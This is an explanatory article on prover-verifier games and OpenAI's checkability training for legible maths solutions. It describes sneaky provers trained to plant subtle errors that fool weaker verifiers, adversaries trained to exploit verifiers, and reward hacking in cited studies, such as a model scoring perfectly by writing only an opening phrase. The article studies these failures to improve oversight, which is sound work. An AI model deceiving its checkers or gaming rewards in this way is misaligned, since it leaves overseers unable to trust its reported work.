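Their example of a valid system that isn't an equilibrium uses the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the claim that the input is odd. The prover sends a number, and its permitted strategies never send 1 for an even input. With probability 5/8 the verifier accepts only the messages 1 and 2, and with probability 3/8 it accepts only 0 and 1. A prover that sends 1 for odd inputs and 0 for even ones always gets true claims accepted, and no permitted prover can get a false claim accepted more than 5/8 of the time, so the system is valid with error rates of 0 and 5/8. It isn't at an equilibrium, because this prover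 could raise its chance of acceptance from 3/8 to 5/8 by sending 2 when the input is 2.

An equilibrium that isn't a valid proof system is more worrying. Hammond and Adam-Day's example of one seems to contain a mistake, because the prover sends 3 for the input 3 when another permitted strategy sends 1, which the verifier always accepts. But they are right that such equilibria can exist, and a simpler case shows why.

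Suppose the verifier can mix two policies. The cautious policy accepts every true claim and accepts any given false claim with probability 1/2. This gives a valid proof system, with worst-case error rates of 0 and 1/2. The careless policy is right about all common claims, but it always rejects one very rare true claim and always accepts one very rare false claim, so both of its worst-case error rates are 1 and it doesn't give a valid proof system. If those two claims are rare enough, though, the verifier minimizes its average loss by using the careless policy almost all the time. OpenAI's game also averages over problems, so a verifier can have a low training loss and still always be wrong about some unusual problem.

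Hammond and Adam-Day's replacement changes both the conversation and the losses. In their protocol, which they call nip, the verifier can question the prover over several turns. Write W₁ for the verifier's highest chance of error on any true claim, and W₀ for its highest chance of error on any false claim. The losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_v = W_1 + W_0, \qquad \mathcal{L}_p = W_1 - W_0$$

Both players benefit when the verifier accepts true claims, but the prover also benefits when the verifier accepts false ones. Rare mistakes now count as much as common ones. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that, if the problem has a valid proof system, the players form one exactly when they are at an approximate equilibrium led by the verifier. A single message lets the verifier check problems in the class NP, whose true claims have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. Asking questions over several turns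 extends this to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

This game is harder to train, because a finite set of examples may not include the worst case. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest adding a third player that searches for the hardest inputs, and letting the prover learn faster than the verifier so that the prover stays close to its best response. They didn't use these methods in their experiments, including one on computer code.

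Their simpler test was to decide whether two networks of about ten points had the same structure. With nip, the verifier learned to do this almost perfectly, while Anil and colleagues' single-message protocol brought no improvement. However, the task favours protocols that let the verifier send messages, because it can then pick a random point in one network and ask the prover for the matching point in the other.

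### When a person's judgement is part of the proof

Classical interactive proofs concern claims with an exact mathematical definition, but whether a passage in a legal contract is acceptable depends on human judgement. Chen and colleagues treat that judgement as an oracle, a source of answers whose workings nobody can inspect. They cite a 2025 proof that no single-prover method can efficiently check every computation that relies on an oracle. If the result depends on all of the oracle's answers, the verifier has to check each one.

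Their own contribution is to find cases in which a single prover is enough. One is a robust task, whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the judgements are wrong. In the most efficient version, the prover commits to a full list of judgements, using a cryptographic fingerprint that prevents later changes, and then proves that these judgements lead to the claimed result. The verifier checks a few of them at random with the human. If a false result would require more than 1% of the judgements to be wrong, 300 random checks would expose it about 95% of the time, whether there were ten thousand judgements or a million.

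This is promising for tasks that combine many separate opinions, but less so for mathematics, because a chain of calculations usually isn't robust. In the problem about Shawna's father, one misplaced 5 changed the answer from 45 to 75. Chen and colleagues' other positive result needs only one question to the oracle, but the oracle's answers must follow a simple algebraic pattern (a low-degree polynomial), and there is no reason to expect human judgement to do that.

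People also make mistakes when they check, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* includes these mistakes in its guarantee. A person puts a series of challenges to a model, rejects the claim at the first failed check, and accepts it after enough passes. Suppose each check, allowing for human error, exposes a false claim at least half the time. Five checks then let through at most 1 false claim in 32. But if the person and the model together complete a round without a mistake 98% of the time, a true claim has about a 90% chance of passing five rounds and only a 67% chance of passing twenty. More checking therefore rejects more false claims but also more true ones. The guarantee against false claims holds whatever the model does, but someone has to establish the error rate of each check, which is feasible for a random test of a conference timetable and much harder for a paragraph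 of reasoning.

### From equilibrium to trained models

All the results about games describe equilibria, which training may not reach. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested this with a related method, prover-estimator debate. The prover splits a claim into smaller claims, and a second model, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks a claim to split further, ideally one that the estimator has badly misjudged. A stronger language model rules on the last claim. In theory, if the estimator's probabilities are accurate and some other conditions hold, honest provers can expect a positive reward and dishonest ones a negative reward.

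Guan and Hou trained small Llama models as both prover and estimator on questions about long passages of text. With 1-billion-parameter models, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did little better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the smaller claims drifted from the original claim, and the estimator gave them all probabilities near one half.

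Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale, because incentives that work at equilibrium don't necessarily give a model anything it can learn from. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because the prover hardly changed during training and so the experiment couldn't show how a prover that responded to the incentives would behave. They also list small models, short debates and noisy rewards among their limitations, and the 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 training steps. The study does show that a reward with good theoretical properties can still fail to teach a model anything.

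## How the training works, step by step

Checkability training, OpenAI's 2024 algorithm, repeats the game in rounds. In each round, a small verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Then a much larger prover, in its helpful and sneaky roles, learns to get high scores from that verifier. The wrong solutions that score well go into the training data for the next verifier.

The training loop differs from the theory because a real verifier can't choose its strategy based on how the prover will respond. The only way to find out how a large language model will respond is to train one. Kirchner and colleagues instead train each new verifier on the solutions that fooled earlier ones, which gives it no protection against tricks that no prover has tried yet.

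### The problems

GSM8K is small, so Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 validated synthetic problems from ChatGPT to have enough data to study how training progresses. Replacing real problems with synthetic ones didn't affect accuracy on the original test set. They acknowledge that some of the synthetic answers may be wrong, but verifiers trained on synthetic data did about as well as those trained on real data.

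Two worked examples in one of their prompts show how flawed problems can go unnoticed. In one, Maria is 30 and her brother is 27, and four years ago their combined age was two fifths of their mother's. The solution correctly concludes that the mother is now 126.5. In the other, 55% of 150 balls are red, which makes 82.5 balls, but the listed answer is 83. The first problem does no harm, because the impossible age does follow from the text. The second is worse, because a grader that compares final answers would mark 82.5 as wrong, which would train the verifier to treat correct working as wrong.

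The researchers split the problems at random into two equal halves, one for training verifiers and one for training provers. A verifier may memorise the answers to its training problems. If the prover trained on the same problems, it could get high scores by giving the memorised answer, whatever the working looked like.

### One round

The prover starts from the same model as in correctness-only training, and the verifier is a smaller member of the GPT-4 family. In the main run, the verifier was trained with about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover.

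1. Collect solutions to the verifier's half of the problems. In the opening round they all come from the starting model. In later rounds, solutions from earlier rounds' provers replace some of them, with an equal share for each round. Each prover contributes as many right solutions as wrong ones.
2. Train a fresh verifier to score the right solutions above the wrong ones.
3. Freeze the verifier and train a fresh prover on the other half of the problems. For each problem, pick the helpful or the sneaky role at random and have the prover write a batch of solutions. The verifier scores them, a program checks the final answers, and the reward combines the two.
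4. Stop when the sneaky role's wrong solutions score as high, on average, as the helpful role's right ones. Add the new prover's solutions to the pool for the next verifier.

Only the mix of solutions carries over from one round to the next. Both models go back to their starting weights, and each round uses the same amount of verifier training and the same number of solutions per problem. If the fourth verifier is harder to fool than the first, the data must be the reason.

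Because the prover starts afresh each round, the final helpful prover has had only one round of reinforcement learning, however many rounds came before. Earlier provers influence it only through the solutions they contributed to the verifier's training data.

Old solutions stay in the training data because a fresh verifier trained only on the latest tricks would not learn to catch earlier ones, and the sneaky prover could go back to them. According to OpenAI, when the data includes all of these solutions, a trick that worked in one round no longer convinces the verifier in the next, so the prover has to find another.

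### How the verifier learns

In the theory, the verifier score lies between 0 and 1. In practice it can be any number, written V(x, z) for solution z to problem x, and the verifier learns by comparing two solutions to the same problem. With c equal to 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one, the verifier minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_V = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \sigma\Big(\big(V(x,z_1)-V(x,z_2)\big)\cdot \operatorname{sign}(c_1-c_2)\Big)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(x,z)^2\right]$$

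where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). The first term comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for turning differences in score into the probability that one item beats another. Suppose one solution scores 2 and another scores 1. If the higher-scoring one is right, the loss is −log σ(1), or about 0.31. If it is wrong, the loss is −log σ(−1), or about 1.31, and training pushes the two scores in the opposite direction. A pair of right solutions, or a pair of wrong ones, teaches the verifier nothing, because the sign is then 0 and the loss doesn't depend on the scores.

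The formula in Kirchner and colleagues' paper is missing a minus sign before the logarithm. A verifier trained to minimise the formula as printed would learn to rank wrong solutions above right ones. The text describes maximising the likelihood that right solutions rank higher, so the missing sign is surely a misprint rather than an error in the experiment.

The second term is a small penalty on the square of each score, which keeps the scores near zero. Comparisons determine only the difference between two scores, so without this penalty, 102 and 101 would work as well as 2 and 1. One of the prover's rewards later gives a right solution its raw score and a wrong one a fixed penalty of −2. If every score for some problem had drifted down to −5, a right solution would get a lower reward than a wrong one.

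For engineering convenience, the researchers chose a loss that compares solutions. In early experiments, training went much the same overall with the more usual cross-entropy loss, which judges one solution at a time. With the comparison loss, a high score marks a solution as better than others to the same problem, so anyone who wanted to accept or reject a single solution would still have to choose a cutoff score.

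### One model, two roles

The helpful and sneaky provers are the same network with different prompts. Both prompts tell the model that it is helping someone learn grade-school mathematics and should explain every step. The sneaky prompt adds a paragraph about a "dishonest mode", described as a study aid. It tells the model to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, not to point it out, and to expect negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious.

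Sharing weights between the two provers makes the sneaky one as capable as the helpful one. This fits a definition of soundness that covers only models of the same kind. But what the network learns in one role can also affect its behavior in the other.

The researchers use PPO, as in correctness-only training, but with a different reward. They tried two rewards that depend on the role and a third based only on convincingness.

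### The two role-based rewards

The reward behind the main results is Signed Relative Convincingness (SRC). The prover writes a batch of solutions to one problem in one role, and the training program subtracts the batch's average score from each score to give a centred score V′. Let c be 1 if the solution is right and h be 1 if the role is helpful, with 0 otherwise. Then

$$R_{\text{SRC}} = \begin{cases} (2c-1)(2h-1)\,V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

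The two brackets multiply to +1 when the solution fits the role and −1 when it doesn't. An above-average solution therefore gets its centred score as the reward if it fits the role, and the negative of that score if it doesn't. Every other solution gets −1, whether or not it is correct.

The alternative, Correctness-Gated Convincingness (CGC), looks at the answer first:

$$R_{\text{CGC}} = \begin{cases} V & \text{if the solution fits the role} \\ -2 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

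The researchers chose −2 because it was lower than practically every score the verifier gave.

Suppose the prover writes four solutions, A to D, with verifier scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, which average 0.5. A and C are correct. The table gives the reward for each solution in either role.

| Solution | Score | Centred score | SRC, helpful | SRC, sneaky | CGC, helpful | CGC, sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
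| A (right) | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 2 | −2 |
| B (wrong) | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −2 | 1 |
| C (right) | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| D (wrong) | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

Under SRC, the helpful prover earns more for B, a fairly convincing wrong solution (−0.5), than for C, an unconvincing right one (−1). This violates a condition of OpenAI's theorem, which requires every solution that fits the prover's role to earn more than every solution that doesn't. CGC meets that condition as long as no score falls below −2.

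SRC still penalises mistakes, however. In the helpful role, a wrong solution with a centred score of 1.2 would earn −1.2, which is worse than the flat −1 for an unconvincing one. The most persuasive errors therefore earn the lowest rewards, and only wrong solutions with centred scores between 0 and 1 are misranked, because they earn more than unconvincing ones.

The reward also has a weakness when the verifier gives all the solutions nearly the same score. If the four scores were 0.02, 0.01, 0 and −0.01, the helpful prover's rewards would be 0.015, −0.005, −1 and −1. Being correct would then add 0.02 to the reward of an above-average solution, while scoring above average would add about 1. In such a batch the prover learns mainly to raise the verifier's score, based on differences that may be noise.

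Kim and Lee, who repeated the experiment with open models, also divided the centred scores by their spread, which keeps the difference between right and wrong from shrinking away. They did this because training was otherwise too slow, and bunched scores may have been part of the reason. (For the separate translator model in their own method, they used a similar reward with a flat penalty of 2 both for not fitting the role and for scoring below average.)

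### Why the reward that breaks the rule did better

In theory CGC is the better reward, but it trained worse. If verifiers are getting harder to fool, the sneaky prover should need more training steps to succeed in each successive round. With CGC, the number of steps fell from the first round to the third and began to rise only from the fifth.

Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers drift into different styles. After the first round, most of the correct solutions in the verifier's data come from helpful provers and most of the wrong ones from sneaky provers. If helpful solutions tended to begin "First we need to" and sneaky ones "We know that", a verifier could get a low loss by reading the first few words without checking any of the arithmetic. The next sneaky prover could then fool it by changing those words.

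Balancing right and wrong solutions doesn't prevent this, because nearly all the wrong ones can still come from the sneaky role. Balancing each role separately would break the link between role and correctness, but a well-trained sneaky prover rarely produces right solutions. At 5% accuracy, it would take about 20 attempts to get one.

The rewards in the table may explain why CGC makes the drift worse. A sneaky prover gets −2 for writing C, which is right, but −1 for writing D, which is wrong and less convincing. Under CGC, it can therefore raise its reward straight away by writing wrong solutions in whatever style comes easily. Under SRC, C and D both get −1, and a wrong solution gets a higher reward only if the verifier also prefers it to the prover's other attempts, so the prover gains nothing from wrong solutions whose style reveals that they are wrong.

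To test whether the two roles' solutions could be told apart, the researchers trained a very small model, called a discriminator, to guess from a solution's text whether the helpful or the sneaky prover had written it. They trained a new discriminator for every 400 steps of prover training and measured its ROC AUC, which is the probability that it correctly orders a random pair of solutions, one from each role. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With SRC, the AUC was close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last. With CGC, the roles were easy to tell apart throughout training.

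SRC doesn't prevent separation at the start, but the separation fades. The discriminator was so small that it could hardly have checked the mathematics, so its success is good evidence of a difference in style. Its failure in the last SRC round is harder to interpret, because by then the sneaky prover takes longer to start giving wrong answers, and while both roles are writing mostly right solutions, there may be little difference to find. The experiment also doesn't show that separation caused CGC's trouble, since nobody removed the difference in style to see whether the verifier then improved.

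The comparison also wasn't quite even, because the researchers tuned the mix of old and new solutions for SRC, with one size of verifier, and then used the same mix for CGC. They acknowledge that better settings or more rounds might have helped. Because CGC's training looked worse, they didn't show its solutions to human checkers, so there is no direct evidence that people would find them less legible.

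### How accuracy changes

Within a round, the helpful and sneaky provers both become steadily more convincing to the verifier. The helpful prover's accuracy rises for most of the round, then slips towards the end. The sneaky prover starts as the same model with a different prompt, and its accuracy eventually collapses as it learns to give wrong answers deliberately.

In the early rounds, the sneaky prover soon finds wrong solutions that score as high as the helpful prover's right ones, even when the errors are simple. In one problem, John sits three exams in a total of three hours. The first takes 45 minutes and the second takes twice as long, which leaves 45 minutes for the third. Late in the opening round, the verifier gave a high score to a sneaky solution that added 45 and 90 to get 110, converted three hours into 150 minutes, and subtracted 110 from 150 to get 33.

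With each round, the sneaky prover needs more training steps before its accuracy drops below 10%, and the helpful prover ends at a higher accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues take this as a sign that the method works as intended. The helpful prover can most easily convince a better verifier by giving correct solutions.

Longer training could also explain some of the improvement. A round in the main run ends when the sneaky prover succeeds, so as that takes longer, the helpful prover gets more practice. The researchers also ran rounds of a fixed length, 4,000 or 8,000 steps, and saw no qualitative difference, so extra practice probably explains at most part of the gain in the main run.

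The helpful prover's decline at the end of each round is more of a problem, because the human test used solutions from the last checkpoint, after the decline had begun. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the shared weights may be the cause, since a network learning to make mistakes as the sneaky prover may start to make them as the helpful one. Another possible cause is SRC, which sometimes rewards a convincing mistake over a clumsy correct answer. Separating the two explanations would require training the provers as two networks with the same reward.

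Kim and Lee saw the same decline in their reproduction, so it is probably not specific to OpenAI's models. They used Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat as the prover and Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier, with 8,000 problems for each. They also changed the method by training the verifier with cross-entropy and replacing PPO, for the prover, with a simpler algorithm that compares each solution's reward with the average for the other solutions to the same problem. Their sneaky prompt openly gives deception as the goal, without presenting the task as a study aid.

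They also gave the sneaky prover the right answer, again to speed up training. Without it, a prover has to work out the right answer to be reliably wrong, or it may give that answer by accident. A sneaky prover that has the answer is a stronger opponent than OpenAI's in one respect, because it only has to make a wrong solution look convincing.

Kim and Lee ended training in their fourth round, when the sneaky prover still had not matched the helpful prover's scores after eight passes through the data. OpenAI says its training ends the same way. A sneaky prover can fall short because the verifier has become hard to fool or because the prover is not good enough at fooling it. The second explanation could well apply to Kim and Lee's result, because their prover was a small model and they adjusted only a small set of added weights during reinforcement learning.

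### Use in deployed models

No AI company has publicly confirmed using checkability training in a deployed model. Shortly before publication, Kirchner described the work to a reporter as "fresh research that we just wrapped up", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI used a game to help AI models explain themselves better* (2024).

Judging by press reports, OpenAI may have been using a descendant of the method in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, which summarises a story by The Information, says that OpenAI was relying more and more on a "universal verifier" that automatically rates a model's responses, even in creative writing. It also says that OpenAI used the verifier for the model that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

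Even if that is accurate, it describes only part of checkability training. The training also requires a grader weaker than the model and a sneaky prover, neither of which The Decoder mentions. A grader that was stronger than the model, or that could look things up, might reward correct answers no matter how hard they were for anyone else to check.

According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the olympiad team used general-purpose reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify, and no formal proof-checking tools. The reward could have come from a learned verifier or from another source, so the team's own account doesn't establish whether there was a universal verifier.

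The blog post *How Confident Are You, ChatGPT?* argues against the verifier theory on the grounds that a model can learn to fool an imperfect verifier instead of solving the problem. It suggests that OpenAI rewarded the model for being confident only when it was right. As evidence, it cites remarks in the model's published olympiad solutions, such as "Good" and "seems hard", which look like a model judging its own progress. But these remarks are weak evidence about the training, because a model trained with a verifier would also have to work without one during the test.

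Yann Dubois, who co-leads a team at OpenAI that worked on GPT-5.5, says in a later interview, The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, that the company applied tools it had built for problems with checkable answers to messier, real-world work. He doesn't say whether any part of the training reward favours solutions that a weaker checker could follow.

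## Whether the verifier becomes harder to fool, and how weak it should be

Soundness requires the verifier to reject every wrong solution that any model like the prover could write. There are far too many such models and solutions to test them all. A test can find a wrong solution that fools the verifier, but if it finds none, it may have missed one. Kirchner and colleagues therefore measured how hard each verifier was to fool by training new adversaries against it and counting the training steps before the adversaries' wrong solutions scored as well as right ones.

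During training, the sneaky prover took longer to succeed in each successive round, which suggested that the verifier was becoming harder to fool. But the sneaky prover shares its weights with the helpful one, and a network that also has to solve problems correctly may just be slower at learning to cheat. The adversaries in the new tests were separate models that only tried to fool the verifier.

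### Three kinds of adversary

All three adversaries were trained with reinforcement learning, but with different rewards. The first used SRC, the role-based reward from the main training, so the only change was that it no longer shared weights with a helpful prover. The second used CGC, to test whether the verifier could also withstand an adversary with different incentives. The third was rewarded only for the verifier's score, whether its answers were right or wrong.

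For the first two, an attack counted as successful once 95% of the adversary's answers were wrong and its wrong solutions scored as high on average as the helpful prover's correct ones from the same round. The score-only adversary counted as successful once fewer than 20% of its answers were correct.

Over five rounds, numbered 0 to 4, the adversaries generally needed more and more steps to fool the verifier. Larger verifiers were harder to fool. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power, after round 0 no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps. When it had a thousandth, the SRC and score-only adversaries could still find exploits until round 4.

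This is good evidence that the verifier became harder to fool, and that shared weights don't explain the whole trend. It is weaker evidence about how many wrong solutions still get past it, because the test for the two role-based adversaries compares averages. If the helpful prover's right solutions average a score of 2 and an adversary's wrong solutions average 1, the adversary has failed, even if the verifier scores a tenth of those wrong solutions at 3, higher than a typical right one.

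### Choosing the best of a balanced batch

Kirchner and colleagues also ran a test they call balanced best-of-n. They gave the verifier a large batch of n solutions to one problem, half right and half wrong, and checked whether the one it scored highest was right. The balance matters because the helpful prover improves from round to round. If 90% of the prover's solutions are right, a verifier that chooses at random will be right 90% of the time, but only half the time in a balanced batch.

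Larger batches make the test harder. Suppose a verifier ranks solutions perfectly except for one blind spot, a trick that appears in 1% of wrong solutions and always gets the top score. With n = 2 there is one wrong solution, so the verifier chooses wrongly 1% of the time. With n = 200 there are 100 wrong solutions, so it chooses wrongly about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), whenever at least one of them contains the trick.

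The researchers sampled up to 2,560 solutions to each test problem from each round's helpful prover, and used only problems with enough correct and incorrect solutions. The verifier's top choice was correct more often in later rounds.

Each verifier judged solutions from the helpful prover of its own round, so the improvement could come from a better verifier, clearer solutions, or both. The difference hardly matters for legibility. A more serious limitation is that the wrong solutions were the helpful prover's own mistakes, so the test doesn't show how the verifier handles solutions written to deceive it.

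### Fewer and more local flaws

The sneaky prover's solutions also indicate what the verifier has learned, because they show which mistakes still get past it. In round 1, the verifier gave a high score to a solution to a problem about Alex, who makes 120 glasses of lemonade and sells 60% of them. The solution discusses the meaning of the word "lemonade", speculates that relatives may have pressured Alex into selling it, and never works out that 48 glasses are left. By round 3, the sneaky prover could write the paint solution, which is almost entirely correct but gets one division wrong.

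To check whether this was a general pattern, Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the validity of small portions of the solutions. In the sneaky prover's wrong solutions, the worst portion scored very low in every round, so GPT-4 could still detect the flaws, but the average score rose. If the number of nonsensical portions falls from four in ten to one in ten, for example, the average rises while the minimum stays the same. The scores suggest that the flaws were becoming fewer and more local, though the average would also rise if the prover merely wrote more correct text around the same flaw.

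Some late solutions contain obvious errors. In another example from round 3, the problem asks how many trees Bart must cut down if each gives 75 pieces of firewood and he burns 5 a day from the start of November to the end of February. The correct answer is 8. The sneaky prover gives November 11 days, leaves out December and January, calculates 28 − 11 as 14, and divides 70 by 75 to get 16.67, which it rounds up to 17. This solution also got a high verifier score, so the verifier was still missing basic arithmetic errors after several rounds of training.

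Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the sneaky prover's subtly wrong solutions to train critics, which are models that find errors in other models' output. In a small pilot, people caught fewer of the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds.

### How weak the verifier should be

Kirchner and colleagues tried verifiers with as little as a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power and as much as the same amount. The method failed at both ends of that range, so the largest verifier was not the best choice, even though larger verifiers were harder to fool.

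| Verifier's computing power, relative to the prover's | Result of checkability training |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, a weak prover and poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Much the same pattern throughout: the helpful prover improves, and the sneaky prover takes longer to succeed |
| Equal | An accurate prover with poor legibility, and a verifier that doesn't become harder to fool |

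With the smallest verifier, the solutions degenerated in the first round. One answer to the problem about Shawna's father begins by repeating that it will "define some useful concepts", then changes the ages into dollars, calculates 3 × 5 as 190, and concludes that "he paid a total of 385 dollars".

The researchers suggest that a verifier this weak may be unable to check the solutions at all. They explain the other extreme by suggesting that a prover very similar to its verifier can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes. Another possible explanation is that a verifier as capable as the prover may be able to work out grade-school answers itself and score a solution by its final answer, so the prover gains little from clear working. That would fit the combination of high accuracy and poor legibility, but the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

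The researchers accept that poor settings might have caused both failures, because they tuned the mix of old and new solutions only for the verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power. They still suspect that the limits are real.

The useful range probably differs between models. In a preliminary run, Kim and Lee used a verifier with 0.5 billion parameters instead of their usual 1.5 billion, and legibility improved only slightly. That verifier was about a fourteenth of the prover's size, a much smaller gap than the one between OpenAI's successful verifiers and their provers. Parameters and computing power are different measures, but the result suggests that a verifier needs a certain level of ability, whatever its size relative to the prover.

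How capable the verifier needs to be depends on the problems. In *Trust but Verify*, Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 questioned the larger Sonnet 4.6 about its answers to very hard exam questions. The answers the procedure marked as more trustworthy were right 15.2% of the time, 7.1 percentage points less often than the rest. Haiku could raise objections only on subjects it had some knowledge of, and it accepted what it couldn't evaluate. A verifier that is this weak for the problems is worse than none, because it leads people to trust answers that are less likely to be right.

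A more capable verifier isn't always more accurate, either. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models, none specially trained as verifiers, on judging one another's solutions. On mathematics problems of medium difficulty, the models' accuracy as judges rose almost linearly with their ability to solve problems. On hard problems, it levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

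Evidence on whether larger verifiers are harder to fool is mixed. *HARVE* (2026) compares eight openly available reward models, which score responses in place of human judges. Each test pairs a good response with one altered to exploit such models. A model with 20 billion parameters did worse than several smaller ones, including one with 3 billion, on most kinds of manipulation. These models came from different developers, so differences in training could outweigh the effect of size. OpenAI's comparison isolates the effect of size better because it varied the size of verifiers within one model family.

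### Training on convincingness alone

The score-only adversary can also be the training method. Kirchner and colleagues call this iterative Goodharting, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. Correct solutions can get high scores too, so the prover's accuracy collapses only when it finds wrong solutions that score well.

Each round ends with that collapse. The researchers then collect equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from the whole round and add them to the training data for a new verifier.

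The collapse generally came later in each successive round, although with a verifier at a thousandth of the prover's computing power it sometimes came earlier. Verifiers with between about 1/300 and 1/100 of the prover's computing power improved most, while smaller ones and one equal to the prover improved less. Up to 1/100, larger verifiers needed fewer rounds before the prover could no longer break them within 8,000 steps.

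But when the researchers tested two of the verifiers against other attacks, from SRC and CGC adversaries, robustness increased over the rounds in only some cases. Balanced best-of-n accuracy did improve for the one size they report. A pilot found no significant change in how well people judged the solutions, so making a verifier harder to fool may not be enough to make a prover's writing clearer to people.

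Repeated retraining has also helped outside mathematics. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained small models to follow general instructions, with a large reward model standing in for human judges. Over four rounds, they retrained a much smaller reward model on the latest responses. Its scores came closer to the large model's, but the gains shrank after three rounds. Some exploitation remained after the fourth round under every design they tried.

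The best design reset the response-writing model each round, as OpenAI did, and kept all the earlier data. Holding the amount of data constant gave worse results. OpenAI did this, so its final verifier may have been easier to fool than necessary.

Theory also supports using fresh data. Balcan and colleagues prove that a verifier trained only on exchanges guided by an expert's verdicts can wrongly accept far more reasoning than one trained on exchanges guided by its own verdicts. One early mistake by the verifier can lead the solution-writing model into errors that the expert's exchanges almost never contain.

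### Why surviving an attack isn't soundness

A verifier may withstand one kind of attack and fail against another. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested process reward models, which score a solution step by step, by searching for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. For a small model called Skywork, the best string raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95. Alibaba's Qwen model resisted, and its average score fell from 0.66 to 0.44.

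They then used reinforcement learning to train a language model to score highly with the same Qwen verifier. Within 100 steps, the model was getting a perfect score without getting any answers right. It had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", which includes no mathematics that could be wrong. The test was harsh, since the model was small and the problems came from a difficult competition, so it had little chance of scoring well by actually solving them. Still, anyone who had tested the verifier only with the token strings would have concluded that it was robust.

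OpenAI's attacks used reinforcement learning, as did the kind that exposed Qwen's weakness, which makes them a better test. But reinforcement learning can reinforce an exploit only if the adversary happens to write it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment with deliberately flawed arithmetic checkers. When the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model never exploited it. In another experiment the survey cites, training against a language-model judge collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly into empty answers. An attack that fails once may therefore succeed on another try.

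Measuring a verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of solutions can't replace testing it with such attacks. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studied verifiers that compare a model's answer with the known one. Some verifiers with extra training were more accurate than general-purpose models on fixed examples, but easier to exploit once a model was trained against them. Verifiers that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict were easily fooled by patterns such as empty characters or garbled text, while those that gave a verdict directly were much harder to fool. OpenAI's verifiers also give a score directly, which is mildly encouraging, though they have the harder task of judging a solution without the known answer.

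Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are far from complete. They write that a fuller test would include the methods researchers use to get around language models' safety training, some of which exploit access to a model's internals. Their adversaries were also no more capable than the helpful prover, in keeping with their definition of soundness.

A stronger prover's wrong solutions could be much harder to catch. In Zhou and colleagues' study, a 72-billion-parameter verifier rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from a weak model, but only 17% of those from a much stronger one. The weak model often contradicted itself, while the stronger one made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it. Neither model was trying to fool the verifier, and the verifier had no adversarial training, so the figures don't predict how OpenAI's verifiers would do. They are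 still a reason to repeat the attacks whenever the prover improves.

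## Whether people judge the solutions more accurately

A small model that checks solutions well is useful, but the safety case for legibility training depends on people judging solutions well too. Kirchner and colleagues tested this with paid contractors, who had less than about a minute to decide whether each solution was right. They ran a small pilot and then a much larger main study. The pilot had serious flaws, so its results are best considered separately.

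### The main study

In the main study, 75 contractors judged solutions to problems from the GSM8K test set, with up to 45 seconds for each solution. The solutions came from the starting model, from the correctness-only model after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps, and from the helpful prover at the end of each round of checkability training.

The researchers looked for one right and one wrong solution to each problem from each model. In each round, about a third of the problems had only right or only wrong solutions among 128 attempts, so they left those problems out. Each contractor judged equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each model, so anyone who approved everything would be right half the time. The researchers excluded four contractors who did no better than chance. They collected 15,983 judgements, a little over 200 per person. They limited each person to four hours of work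 because practice or tiredness might have affected the results.

One of the tasks is to find the total weight of a container with five animals in it. A pink frog, a blue beetle and a green toad weigh 50 pounds each, a yellow snake weighs 60, a red bird weighs 30, and the container itself weighs 20. The solution finds all these weights and gives the correct total, 260. But it also states that the frog "is a green toad", and it repeats the whole sum each time it adds another number. The instructions told contractors to be lenient about language, to judge the mathematics of the whole solution, and to guess if they ran out of time. They couldn't use a calculator or scratch paper. OpenAI paid them for completing tasks and didn't tell them which of their judgements were right.

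The contractors judged the whole solution, but the paper counts a solution as correct if its final answer is right. So a contractor who followed the instructions and rejected bad reasoning that happened to reach the right answer would have been marked wrong. This probably had the most effect on the correctness-only model's later solutions, which were largely unintelligible.

### What improved

The contractors could reliably tell the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. They were noticeably slower and less accurate with solutions from the model trained only for correctness. The decline was greatest on problems the model often got wrong, where people most need to check.

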